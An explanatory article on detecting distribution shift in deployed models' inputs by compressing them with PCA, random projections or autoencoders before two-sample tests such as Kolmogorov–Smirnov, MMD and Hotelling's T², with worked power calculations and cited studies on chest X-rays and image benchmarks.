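# PCA, random projections and autoencoders as reductions before testing for distribution shift

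## Testing for a change in inputs after compressing them

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or validate a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. Validation results hold only for inputs like those in the validation data, so operators have reason to watch for shift. They often cannot monitor accuracy itself, because the true outcomes arrive late or never, but they have the inputs from the first day. They can compare a reference sample (inputs from the period or dataset used to build or validate the model) with a new sample (inputs collected after deployment) using a two-sample test, which assesses whether two samples come from the same distribution. Images and other rich inputs have thousands of dimensions, which makes such tests weak or slow, so practitioners usually compress the inputs first. The choice of compression affects which changes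 the test can find.

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, together with a classifier that predicts 14 findings from each image. The diagnosis that would confirm or refute a prediction may come days, weeks or months after the scan, and paying people to label images sooner is expensive. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, a previously uncommon pattern of lung opacities became frequent, and fewer patients came in with other diseases. The classifier's AUROC, a measure of how well its scores rank patients with a finding above patients without it, barely changed. A two-sample test on the compressed images joined with the classifier's outputs detected the shift, though with a delay.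 The stable AUROC suggests that the shift did this classifier little harm on average. The alarm was still a reason to check, since the hospital's validation data no longer described its patients.

Some changes can't be detected by testing inputs alone. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) distinguishes changes in the inputs from concept drift, in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changes but the distribution of inputs doesn't. For example, if doctors redefine a disease but the patient population stays the same, the distribution of X-rays doesn't change.

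### The null hypothesis and the two errors

The reference sample is drawn from a distribution p and the new sample from a distribution q. A shift is any difference between p and q, so the null hypothesis is p = q. The test computes a number from the samples, called the test statistic, and rejects the null hypothesis when it exceeds a threshold. Equivalently, the test rejects when the p-value is small. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one if there were no shift.

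A test for distribution shift can report a shift when there is none, or miss one that is there. The probability of the first error is the false-alarm rate (or Type I error rate), which the operator caps in advance, usually at 5%. The test's power is the probability that it detects a shift when there is one.

A test's power, the probability that it detects a shift, depends on the shift and the sample size. Researchers estimate it by repeatedly drawing samples from two different distributions, running the test and counting the rejections. To simulate a shift, Kore and colleagues drew part of the new sample from men's X-rays only and the rest as before. With 500 images per sample, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when the men-only part reached half of the new sample. With 4,000 images, it fell below 0.05 once that part reached 40%. If a test on a small sample detects no shift, that is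 therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed.

### The pipeline

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, set out the procedure on which Kore and colleagues later drew. One of their datasets was CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, hence 3,072 numbers. They proceeded as follows:

1. Fit a reduction, a map from D input dimensions to a much smaller number K, on 40,000 training images. Here D was 3,072 and K was 32.
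2. Freeze the reduction and apply it to held-out validation images, which serve as the reference sample, and to the new images.
3. Run a two-sample test on the two sets of compressed inputs, or codes, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.
4. Report a shift if the test rejects.

If the map is frozen and p = q, the codes also share one distribution, so a valid test on the codes keeps its false-alarm rate even if the operator chose a bad reduction. But the codes can still have the same distribution when p and q differ, because different inputs can have the same code. A poor choice of reduction therefore lowers the test's power to detect a real shift.

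The compression itself can take several forms, and four of them recur in the literature.

- **Principal component analysis (PCA)** finds perpendicular directions in the training data, ordered by how much the data vary along them. The usual version keeps the K directions with the largest variance and drops the rest.
- **Sparse random projection (SRP)** computes each of the K output numbers as a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights drawn at random and most of them zero. It learns nothing from the data, which makes it cheap.
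- **A trained autoencoder (TAE)** is a neural network with an encoder that compresses the input and a decoder that rebuilds it, trained to make the rebuilt version close to the original. For shift detection the operator discards the decoder and tests the encoder's codes.
- **An untrained autoencoder (UAE)** uses the same encoder with its random initial weights left as they are. It is a random reduction too, but a nonlinear one.

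A tutorial for Frouros, an open-source Python library for drift detection, runs the whole pipeline on MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. It uses 40,000 images for the classifier, 19,000 others to train an autoencoder that compresses each image to five numbers, and 1,000 more as the reference sample. The test gave a p-value of 0.77 for 1,000 new, unaltered images, and 0.0002 both for blurred images and for images with an elastic distortion.

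The same example is a warning about step 4. Blurring lowered the classifier's accuracy from 99% to 97%, while the distortion lowered it to 83%, yet the test statistic was twice as large for the blurred images. In a more extreme example, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, 2026) altered the internal representations of two chest X-ray classifiers only along directions that the final layer ignores, so every output stayed the same to about thirteen decimal places. A test on PCA codes raised an alarm in all six trials. The alarms were correct because the representations had changed, but the change could not have affected any prediction.

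### The two tests

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of a single numeric variable. Its statistic is the largest gap, over all values z, between the fraction of the reference sample at or below z and the same fraction of the new sample. The test assumes no particular shape for the distributions. Where differences in the tails matter, the 2025 paper on digital health monitoring recommends the Anderson–Darling test instead.

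Codes have K dimensions, so the operator runs K such tests, and each one adds to the chance of a false alarm. With 32 independent tests at 5% each, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. Under the Bonferroni correction, the operator reports a shift only if the smallest p-value is below α/K, where α is the permitted false-alarm rate for the whole procedure. For 32 dimensions at 5%, that threshold is 0.0016. The probability that at least one of K events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, here K × α/K = α, however the dimensions depend on one another. Rabanser and colleagues chose the correction because it holds under any such dependence, though they called it conservative.

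The KS test with Bonferroni correction looks at one dimension at a time. If two dimensions become correlated while each keeps its own distribution, none of the K tests has anything to find. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed into a joint test on all dimensions, does not have this gap. It starts from a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two inputs. The common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which gives 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that the operator usually sets from the median distance between points. The estimate of squared MMD is then

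average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

If the samples come from the same distribution, the similarities within and between them are equal on average and the sum is near zero. It can be slightly negative, as with the unaltered digits in the Frouros tutorial. Gretton and colleagues explain that with a Gaussian kernel the true MMD is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so with enough data the test can in principle find any shift in the codes.

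The threshold above which the estimate counts as a shift depends on the unknown distributions, so it is usually set with a permutation test. The test pools the two samples, shuffles them, splits the pool into groups of the original sizes and recomputes the statistic. Each shuffle gives one value of the kind to expect when there is no shift. Including the original, B shuffles give B + 1 values. *MMD Two-sample Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Missing Data* (2024) sets the threshold at the ⌈α(B + 1)⌉-th largest of these, which is the 50th largest for 999 shuffles at the 5% level. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% at any sample size. Repeating the calculation for every shuffle is slow, and *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) offers a variant that runs hundreds of times faster but loses about a factor of √2 in power.

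### Why the reduction needs its own data

The permutation threshold relies on the pooled sample being exchangeable when p = q, which means that swapping inputs between the reference and new samples doesn't change their joint distribution. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) derives the guarantee on false alarms from this property. A reduction fitted on separate training data preserves the property because it treats every input in both samples the same way.

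Fitting a reduction on the reference sample alone can make the test report a shift that does not exist. PCA, for example, finds the directions along which the reference inputs vary most, and part of that variation is due to chance. New inputs from the same distribution do not share the chance part, so their codes vary less.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the inputs are pure noise with variance 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions, and the reference sample has 1,000 of them. By a standard result of random-matrix theory, the variance of the reference sample along its own first principal component is about (1 + √3.072)², or 7.6, while new inputs have variance 1 along the same direction. The reference sample has no variance along the last components, because 1,000 points cannot span 3,072 dimensions, but new inputs still have variance 1 there. Real images have far more structure than noise, so the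 reference sample's variance along their leading components is inflated much less.

Operators short of data sometimes accept some dependence between the data used to fit the reduction and the data used in the test. Badea and colleagues fitted PCA on 2,000 reference images and drew the 200 reference images for each test from the same 2,000, and they acknowledge a "residual fit–test dependence". As a check, they compared reference images with unaltered monitoring images 30 times for each of two classifiers, and counted two false alarms for one classifier and one for the other. These counts are compatible with a false alarm rate of 5%, but also with a much higher one, since the 95% confidence interval for two alarms in 30 comparisons is 0.8% to 22%.

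Fitting the reduction to the pooled samples would preserve the symmetry needed for a permutation test, but every new sample would require a new reduction. Sparse random projections and untrained autoencoders avoid this problem because they are not fitted to data.

### Why compress at all

Every reduction discards information, and the main reason to use one anyway is that it can increase the test's power. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, simulated two Gaussian distributions with variance 1 in every dimension and means that differed by 1 along a single axis. As they added dimensions in which the distributions did not differ, the power of the MMD test fell for every kernel setting they tried.

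The test loses power in higher dimensions because the shift changes the average squared distance between inputs by a small amount relative to the spread of those distances. In d dimensions, the squared distance averages 2d between two inputs from the same distribution and 2d + 1 between inputs from different distributions. With 32 dimensions, the test has to distinguish an average of 64 from 65, when individual squared distances have a standard deviation of 16. With 3,072 dimensions, it has to distinguish 6,144 from 6,145, against a standard deviation of 157. A reduction that kept only the relevant axis would restore most of the lost power.

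The result depends on how the shift grows with the dimension. Reddi and colleagues point out that in one experiment Gretton and colleagues moved the mean along every axis at once, and that power then fell only slowly as the dimension grew. They consider that comparison unfair because each added dimension increases the total difference between the distributions. For a monitor, the benefit of compression depends on whether a real shift resembles a change along one axis among thousands or a small change along all of them, which is an empirical question.

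A second reason to compress the inputs is to reduce computation, though this matters less than it may seem to. The standard MMD estimate compares every pair of inputs, so its computation grows as N²d for N pooled inputs of d dimensions (Choi and Kim, 2024, *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features*). Reducing the inputs from 3,072 dimensions to 32 divides the computation per pair by 96 but doesn't change the number of pairs. Rabanser and colleagues ran their kernel tests on at most 1,000 new inputs, but ran the KS tests on 10,000.

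Reducing the inputs before running KS tests allows a less strict Bonferroni correction, because there are fewer dimensions to test. Testing all 3,072 raw dimensions instead of 32 reduced ones lowers the threshold from 0.0016 to 0.000016. With 1,000 inputs in each sample, the usual large-sample formula gives a required gap between the cumulative fractions of about 0.085 for 32 tests and 0.108 for 3,072. Detecting a gap of a given size therefore takes about 64% more data without the reduction. A strong change in a few raw dimensions can still be detected despite the stricter threshold. Rabanser and colleagues found such a change in the official split of MNIST into training and test images, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. A KS test on the raw pixels gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ for 784 pixels.

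### Whole samples and single inputs

A two-sample test produces one result for a whole sample. Flagging individual unusual inputs, known as anomaly or out-of-distribution detection, is a different task, and success at one does not imply success at the other. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, study shifts in which the mix of patients or imaging equipment changes between validation and deployment. Each image may then be of a kind already in the validation data, with only the proportions changed, so a detector that examines images one by one has nothing to flag. Conversely, one corrupted scan among 10,000 may be dangerous for the patient but hardly changes the sample's distribution. Rabanser and colleagues state that their framework cannot decide whether a given input is an outlier, and they suggest that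 outlier detection may suit cases in which only a tenth of the new inputs have changed.

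## How compression can hide a shift

Compressing the inputs with a fixed map, linear or not, leaves the false-alarm rate intact but can hide a real shift. This follows from the data-processing inequality. Applying the same map to data from two distributions can lower the divergence between them, a measure of how much they differ, but cannot raise it. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017) state this inequality in *Fano's inequality for random variables* for a broad family of divergences, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probability densities.

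A test is itself a map from a pair of samples to an alarm or no alarm, so its power can exceed its false-alarm rate only as far as the divergence between the code distributions allows. If that divergence is zero, the power equals the false-alarm rate, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm 5% of the time whether or not the hidden shift is there. Lopes, Jacob and Wainwright (2011), in *A More Powerful Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection*, call this "blind guessing at level α". More data doesn't help, because for independent inputs the Kullback–Leibler divergence between whole samples is the divergence for a single input times the number of inputs, which is still zero.

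Operators can check the false-alarm rate by repeatedly comparing unshifted samples with each other, but they can't check the rate of missed shifts this way because they have no samples of future shifts. They can simulate shifts, but the result depends on which ones they think to simulate.

### The signal in a mean shift

For Gaussian data there is an exact formula for how much of a mean shift survives a linear reduction. Suppose that reference and new inputs have the same covariance matrix S, and that the mean moves by a vector d. With n reference inputs and m new ones, the difference between the two sample means, x̄ − ȳ, has covariance (1/n + 1/m)S. A suitable test statistic is the squared length of that difference, measured in units of its own random variation:

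(nm/(n + m)) (x̄ − ȳ)ᵀS⁻¹(x̄ − ȳ).

Without a shift, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with D degrees of freedom, one for each dimension. With a shift, it follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, which lies further to the right. The noncentrality parameter, which sets how far, is the signal available to the test:

λ = (nm/(n + m)) dᵀS⁻¹d.

In practice the operator has to estimate S, which turns the test into Hotelling's T² test. Its statistic follows a scaled F distribution with the same noncentrality parameter. For a fixed number of dimensions, the power rises strictly with λ, as Perlman (2019) notes in *On the Feasibility of Parsimonious Variable Selection for Hotelling's T²-test*.

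A linear reduction multiplies each input by the transpose of a D × K matrix U. The codes have mean shift Uᵀd and covariance UᵀSU, so the same formula gives their signal:

λ_U = (nm/(n + m)) (Uᵀd)ᵀ(UᵀSU)⁻¹(Uᵀd).

Lopes and colleagues use the fact that λ_U never exceeds λ. Rescaling the inputs to have identity covariance shows why. The shift becomes the vector S^(−1/2)d, whose squared length is dᵀS⁻¹d, and the reduction amounts to an orthogonal projection of this vector onto K dimensions, which cannot lengthen it.

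The signal is zero exactly when Uᵀd = 0, that is, when d is perpendicular to every direction the reduction keeps. Rotating or rescaling the inputs does no harm by itself. Jacob, Neuvial and Dudoit (2010) point out in *Gains in Power from Structured Two-Sample Tests of Means on Graphs* that an invertible linear map leaves Hotelling's statistic unchanged, so PCA that kept all D components would lose nothing in this test.

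Losing a little signal reduces power only slightly. Wang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Calibration and Power Benchmarks in Two-Sample Random-Integration Tests*, derives a bound for Gaussian tests that put some weight on every direction and extra weight on a chosen one. If the chosen direction misses an amount r of the signal, power is at most 1 − e^(−r/2) lower than with the best choice of direction. The bound is 5 percentage points for r = 0.1 and 39 for r = 1. For r = 36 it is practically 100, so it guarantees nothing.

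Principal components are uncorrelated in the data that define them, so for PCA the signal splits into a sum with one term per component:

λ = (nm/(n + m)) × Σ (d_j/σ_j)².

Here d_j is the shift along component j, σ_j is the standard deviation of the data along it, and d_j/σ_j is the standardized shift. A small shift along a component with little variance can therefore be as easy to detect as a large shift along a component with much variance. *Hotelling's test for highly correlated data* (2010) gives an example with two strongly correlated variables. Moving the two variables in opposite directions by 0.513 units gives about the same power as moving both in the same direction by 2.236 units. These figures match a correlation of 0.9, for which the variance is 1.9 along the direction of the variables' sum and 0.1 along the direction of their difference.

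A reduction can lose signal by dropping variables that haven't shifted, if they are correlated with the ones it keeps. Suppose two variables have correlation ρ and only the first shifts. By Perlman's formulas, the signal in the pair is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the signal in the first variable alone, or 5.3 times for ρ = 0.9. The pair has more signal because a joint test can use the second variable to predict and subtract most of the random variation in the first.

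### A worked example with 100 directions

An invented example shows how large these effects can be. All its figures come from calculation, not from an experiment.

The inputs are Gaussian with 100 uncorrelated directions. The ten leading directions each have variance 9, and the 90 trailing directions each have variance 0.25. The leading ones hold 90 of the 112.5 units of variance, or 80%, roughly the share that Rabanser and colleagues' 32 components held for CIFAR-10. PCA with K = 10 would keep exactly these ten. The two samples have n = m = 200 inputs each, so nm/(n + m) = 100.

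A mean shift of 0.6 standard deviations has length 1.8 along a single leading direction, where the standard deviation is 3, and length 0.3 along a single trailing direction, where it is 0.5. The signal is 100 × 0.6² = 36 in both cases. With S known and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chi-squared test has approximately the following power.

| Directions tested | Shift along a leading direction | Shift along a trailing direction |
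|---|---|---|
| 10 leading | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| 90 trailing | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| All 100 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

PCA with ten components detects the leading shift almost every time but detects the trailing shift no more often than it raises a false alarm. Doubling both samples to 400 inputs doubles the signal to 72. The test on all 100 directions then detects either shift with probability 0.99, but the test on the ten leading directions still detects the trailing shift only 5% of the time.

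The table also shows that compression can help. When the shift lies along a leading direction, discarding the other 90 dimensions raises the power from 0.73 to 0.99, although the signal stays at 36. This is because each extra dimension adds noise to the statistic and raises the threshold. In 10 dimensions the threshold is 18.3, and the shifted statistic averages 46 with a standard deviation of 13. In 100 dimensions the threshold is 124, and the statistic averages 136 with a standard deviation of 19. More generally, Jacob and colleagues prove for Hotelling's test that dropping dimensions raises the power whenever the dropped dimensions hold less than a certain amount of signal. Their later paper, *More power via graph-structured tests for differential expression of gene networks* (2012), adds that if the whole shift lies in the first k coefficients, testing only those gives strictly more power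 than testing more coefficients as well.

The advantage can be larger when the test has to estimate the covariance. Perlman works out an extreme case with two variables and three observations, where a test on one variable often beats the joint test for large shifts. If only one variable moves and the false-alarm rate is 5%, this holds for every correlation between −0.987 and 0.987, even though dropping the other variable loses signal. Three observations are far too few to estimate a covariance matrix well, so the case illustrates the trade-off but doesn't show how large it is for a monitor with hundreds of inputs.

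The KS test with Bonferroni correction behaves similarly in the example. A shift of 0.6 standard deviations creates a gap of 0.236 between the true cumulative distributions along the shifted direction. With 200 inputs per sample, the usual large-sample formula requires an observed gap of 0.173 for significance with 10 tests, 0.202 with 90 and 0.204 with 100. Testing fewer directions therefore makes the shift easier to detect, but only if the shifted direction is among them, since the true gap is zero in every other direction.

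### Shifts that survive in part

Rabanser and colleagues speculate that shifts that leave the codes exactly unchanged "may be exceedingly unlikely" without an adversary, but a test can also miss a shift when a little of it survives the reduction. Suppose the mean in the 100-direction example moves by the same small amount along every direction. The ten leading directions then contain 10% of the shift's squared length but only 0.3% of its signal, because the movement is much smaller relative to their larger standard deviations. If the total signal is 36, about 0.11 remains after PCA with ten components, and the test's power is barely above 5%.

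More data eventually helps here because the remaining signal is small but not zero. Raising that signal to 36 would take about 325 times as many inputs in each sample, or 65,000 instead of 200.

Random projections usually lose only part of the signal. Lopes and colleagues note that if the weights are Gaussian, the projection of a nonzero mean shift is nonzero with probability 1. But the remaining signal can be small, as Ouyang, Peng and colleagues (2026) show in *Random Projection Tests via Cauchy Combination for Two-Sample Mean*. When no direction has a variance close to zero or extremely large, dᵀS⁻¹d after projection is of the order of K/D times the squared length of the shift. They conclude that the projected test may fail to reject if the original shift isn't strong enough. For example, if all 100 directions had equal variance, a random projection to ten dimensions would keep a tenth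 of the signal on average, reducing 36 to 3.6. With a signal of 3.6, a chi-squared test in ten dimensions has a power of about 0.19.

### Added noise

A worn sensor or a lower radiation dose can make images noisier without changing the average image. Then d = 0, so the signal formula gives zero for any reduction, and the operator needs a test that responds to differences in spread, such as the KS test or MMD.

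Return to the 100 directions and add independent noise of variance 0.25 to each of them:

- Along a leading direction the variance rises from 9 to 9.25, or by 2.8%.
- Along a trailing direction it doubles, from 0.25 to 0.5.
- Along a dense random direction, one with similar weight on all 100 axes, it rises from about 1.125 to 1.375, or by 22%.

These percentages lead to very different sample sizes. For a test that compares the variances of two Gaussian samples along one direction, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the usual large-sample approximation gives about 65 inputs per sample along a trailing direction, 780 along the dense random direction and 42,000 along a leading one. Testing several directions together would change these numbers, but their order depends on the ratio of the noise to the variance already present.

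PCA with ten components preserves some of this shift because the noise also affects the leading directions. If the noise affected only the trailing directions, PCA would erase it, but a dense random direction would still reflect it because it mixes all 100 axes.

### Changes in correlation

The dependence between variables can also change while each variable's own distribution stays the same. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tests such a change in generated data by altering the mechanism that links the variable "work_interfere" to the variable "treatment". A classifier's precision fell substantially, but KS tests on the two variables gave p-values well above 0.05 at every step, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a second measure of change in each variable, stayed far below its alarm threshold. Both checks used the raw variables, without compression.

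A linear reduction can make a change in correlation visible to such one-dimensional tests, because it mixes variables. *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?* (Tveten, 2019) analyses two Gaussian variables with variance 1 and correlation ρ. When ρ is positive, the principal components are their sum and their difference, scaled to unit length, with variances 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. If the correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.8, neither variable changes on its own. The leading component's variance falls from 1.9 to 1.8 (5%), while the trailing component's doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. PCA with K = 1 would keep 95% of the original variance and discard the component where the change is easy to find.

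Tveten proves that the trailing component is more sensitive than the leading one to any change in the correlation of two such variables, unless the correlation both changes sign and becomes stronger. He measures sensitivity by the Hellinger distance between a component's distributions before and after the change, which here depends only on the ratio of the two variances. *Sensitivity of principal components to system changes in the presence of non-stationarity* (2022) calls changes in correlation the prominent use case for monitoring with PCA, since operators can detect changes in means and standard deviations by comparing those values directly.

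For Gaussian data with an unchanged mean, a linear reduction hides a change in covariance completely whenever UᵀSU stays the same. This can happen even if the change involves a retained direction. Suppose that one leading and one trailing direction in the 100-direction example become correlated at 0.8, while each keeps its variance. The joint distribution of the codes from the ten leading directions stays the same, as does that of the codes from the 90 trailing ones. A separate test on either set therefore can't detect the change, even with MMD. Only a reduction that includes parts of both directions can reveal it.

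### Nonlinear maps

Compression discards the differences among inputs that share a code. For a linear map, these inputs form a flat set parallel to the discarded subspace. An autoencoder's encoder is nonlinear, so the set can be curved, and there is no single discarded subspace. In either case, a distribution of inputs is determined by how often each code occurs and how the inputs with each code are distributed. A shift that changes only how inputs with the same code are distributed cannot be detected from the codes.

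Suppose a nonlinear reduction maps each point in the plane to its distance from the origin, and the reference inputs lie evenly around a circle centred on the origin. If the new inputs all gather at one place on the circle, the mean moves by the radius, but the reduction still gives the same value for every input. A linear projection onto almost any line would reveal this shift.

The same nonlinear code can reveal a shift that is harder to find by other means. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, compares points on a hollow shell with points that fill a ball, scaled so that the two clouds have the same mean and covariance. Comparing means and covariances cannot distinguish the clouds in any linear projection, but their distributions of distance from the centre differ. If the code recorded only each point's direction from the centre, the shell and the ball would again have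 the same distribution of codes.

If the encoder is smooth, the linear analysis still applies approximately to small changes. Moving an input x by a small vector d changes its code by approximately J(x)d, where J(x) is the K × D matrix of the encoder's derivatives at x. This product is zero for at least D − K independent directions of d. With 3,072 input dimensions and 32 code dimensions, as in Rabanser and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, every image has at least 3,040 independent directions in which a sufficiently small change leaves its code almost unchanged.

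PCA discards the same directions for every image, so adding one fixed pattern to all images can leave their codes unchanged. The directions a nonlinear encoder discards can vary from image to image, so a fixed pattern that leaves one image's code unchanged may alter another's. Whether the encoder hides the shift depends on how the pattern lines up with the discarded directions across the whole sample. The architecture and weights determine this alignment, and no formula as simple as λ_U can predict whether the shift will be hidden.

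## The case for keeping the directions of greatest variance

Most conventional monitoring methods based on PCA keep the leading components. *Large Multistream Data Analytics for Monitoring and Diagnostics in Manufacturing Systems* (2018) gives the usual reason: these components contain more information about the process. They don't necessarily contain more information about a change in the process, as the 100-direction example showed, but there are better arguments for keeping them.

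### How PCA computes the codes

PCA starts from n training inputs with D numbers each and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the mean μ of the training inputs and subtract it from each of them.
2. Decide whether to standardize, which means dividing each variable by its standard deviation in the training data.
3. Compute the D × D covariance matrix S. Its entry for two variables is the average product of their centred values.
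4. Find the eigenvectors of S, the unit vectors v for which Sv = λv. The eigenvalue λ is the variance of the data along v.
5. Sort the eigenvectors by eigenvalue and keep the first K.
6. Replace each input x by its K scores vᵀ(x − μ), one for each eigenvector kept.

Among linear reductions to K numbers, keeping the K directions of greatest variance minimizes the total squared error in reconstructing the training inputs. However, PCA does not account for distribution shift when choosing these directions.

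The frozen reduction includes the mean and standard deviations as well as the eigenvectors, because centring the new sample on its own mean would erase any mean shift before the test.

The scores also have very different scales, which affects MMD with a Gaussian kernel because it depends on distances between codes. If the standard deviation is 30 for the first score and 3 for the tenth, the first contributes 100 times as much to the average squared distance. Dividing each score by its standard deviation in the training data gives the retained components equal weight. The KS test uses only the order of the values, so rescaling a score doesn't change its result.

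### Units and standardization

Changing the unit of one variable can change which direction PCA keeps. Suppose the inputs are patients' weight and height, with standard deviations of 15 kg and 10 cm and a correlation of 0.5. The new patients are 7.5 kg heavier on average and equally tall. PCA with K = 1 gives the following results.

| Form of the data | Leading component | Standardized shift along it |
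|---|---|---|
| Kilograms and metres | Almost entirely weight | 0.50 |
| Kilograms and millimetres | Almost entirely height | 0.006 |
| Both variables standardized | Weight and height equally | 0.29 |

The patients are the same in every row. With both components, the standardized shift available to a joint test would be 0.58, whatever the units.

Tools for tabular data therefore tend to standardize features before applying PCA. *Data Reconstruction with PCA*, from the documentation of the monitoring library NannyML, describes a preprocessing step that puts all features on the same scale. Menelaus, another open-source library, standardizes by default with the mean and standard deviation of the reference data.

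Whether to standardize is less obvious for images, because all pixels already share a unit. Without standardization, the pixels that vary a lot, often those in the middle of the picture, dominate the leading components. Standardizing gives a pixel that contains little except sensor noise as much weight as one that shows anatomy. A pixel that is always black in the training data has a standard deviation of zero, so the operator can't divide by it and has to drop the pixel or leave it unscaled.

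### Changes that move many inputs together

A longer exposure brightens nearly every pixel. Leading components are well suited to detecting such changes because they tend to describe variation that many pixels share. If every pair of pixels is positively correlated, the first eigenvector's weights are all positive, so its score is a weighted average of brightness over the whole image.

If every pair of 50 standardized pixels has a correlation of 0.9, the leading component is their common brightness, with variance 45.1, or 90% of the total. The other 49 components have variance 0.1 each. If all 50 pixels brighten by 0.3 standard deviations, the whole shift lies along the leading component. With 200 inputs in each sample, a chi-squared test on that component's score has a power of 0.88. A test on all 50 components has a power of only 0.25, because the other 49 add noise but no signal.

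If only one pixel brightens by 0.3 standard deviations, the test on all 50 components detects the change more than 99% of the time, because the pixel's expected value can be predicted from the other 49 pixels. The test on the leading component detects it 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. In the manufacturing study's simulation, a random tenth of the variables moved by 0.05 standard deviations, and the leading components also failed to show the change. Because of results like these, some researchers prefer the trailing components. Tveten found them more sensitive on average in simulations, though this varied strongly between cases.

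A change in scanner gain multiplies every pixel by the same factor, so a 10% increase raises the variance along every component by 21%. It also moves the mean image, unless that image is zero. The leading components have no special advantage for detecting the change in variance, but a few of them are enough, and testing only those avoids the noise of testing thousands.

Similarly, increasing the contrast stretches all pixel values away from a fixed grey level, which multiplies the variation along every component and can move the mean.

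### Reliable estimates

Operators estimate the principal components from a finite sample, and sampling error usually affects the leading components less. Suppose an operator estimates the covariance matrix of the 100-direction example from 200 inputs. By standard random-matrix approximations, the estimated variances of the ten leading components range from about 5.4 to 13.5, while the true value for each is 9. The estimates for the 90 trailing components range from about 0.03 to 0.7, while the true value for each is 0.25. The true variance of the component with the smallest estimate is therefore about nine times that estimate.

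Errors of this kind don't raise the false-alarm rate if the operator fits PCA on separate data, but they make the trailing components hard to use. Their order is largely due to chance, and an operator who scales them by their estimated standard deviations gives some of them far too much weight. However, the sample determines the subspace containing all 90 exactly as well as it determines the leading subspace, because the former is what remains after removing the ten leading directions.

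Nguyen and Vreeken (2015), in *Linear-time Detection of Non-linear Changes in Massively High Dimensional Time Series*, warn that even PCA restricted to the leading directions needs a large window of data when there are many dimensions, because the covariance matrix is otherwise unstable. The usual computation time also grows with the cube of the number of dimensions. They therefore compute the components from a sample of the variables, chosen with probability proportional to variance, and then extend them to the rest.

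### The argument from changes in the original variables

In *A PCA-Based Change Detection Framework for Multidimensional Data Streams*, Qahtan, Alharbi and colleagues (2015) use PCA to replace one comparison in many dimensions with several one-dimensional comparisons, because probability densities are far easier to estimate in one dimension. Tran, Fan and Shahabi (2019) cite them for the claim that a change in the mean, variance or correlation of the original variables also appears in the PCA scores. Nguyen and Vreeken credit them with the stronger conclusion that the directions with large eigenvalues are more relevant for detecting change.

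The claim about the scores always holds if PCA keeps every component, but if PCA drops some, the claim needs a further assumption about where the change lies.

Suppose that after standardization one variable moves by δ standard deviations, and that it has weight w_j in component j. Its variance and the signal from its shift are then spread over the components as follows, leaving out the factor for sample size:

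variance of the variable along component j = λ_j w_j²

signal along component j = δ² w_j²/λ_j.

A large eigenvalue increases the share of a variable's variance that a component contains, but decreases the signal in that component when the variable shifts. The leading components can therefore represent a variable almost fully while its shift is almost invisible in them. In the example with 50 pixels, the leading component contains 90% of each pixel's variance, but less than 0.01% of the signal when one pixel shifts alone. A change in an original variable usually leaves some trace in the components with large eigenvalues, but the trace may be too small to detect.

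The loss is smaller if the operator keeps nearly all the variance. The Menelaus detector, which follows Qahtan and colleagues, keeps 99% by default, and Tran and colleagues keep 99.9%. In the 50-pixel example, keeping 99% takes about 45 of the 50 components, most of which have little variance. Good results at such a setting are weak evidence for a much shorter code, such as the 32 components for CIFAR-10 that held about 80% of the variance.

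Qahtan and colleagues report that their framework was more accurate than two baseline methods and needed less computation, on both synthetic and real data. According to Tran and colleagues, Qahtan's group counted a detection as correct if it came less than two windows after the change. The detectors also differ in how they estimate densities and set thresholds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing leading components.

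The outcome of any simulation also depends on where its designer puts the shift. Goldenberg and Webb (2020), in *PCA-based drift and shift quantification framework for multidimensional data*, generate mean shifts by fixing the total Σ(d_j/σ_j)², splitting it at random and assigning the parts to the components. This design favours neither high-variance nor low-variance components. If the random parts all have the same expected size, keeping 10 of 100 components preserves a tenth of the total on average. For Gaussian data with a total of 8, keeping a tenth would reduce the squared Hellinger distance (0 for identical distributions, 1 for distributions that never overlap) from 0.63 to 0.10.

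The Menelaus detector, which works on streaming data, fits PCA on a reference window, projects a sliding test window onto the same components and computes the divergence between the two windows along each component. It uses the largest divergence as the change score. A Page–Hinkley test then raises an alarm when the score shows a large enough sustained rise above its running average.

Scoring the components one at a time has the same weakness as running separate KS tests. Nguyen and Vreeken object that such detectors assume the components are independent, whereas PCA only makes them uncorrelated in the reference window. Their method compares selected pairs of components as well as single ones.

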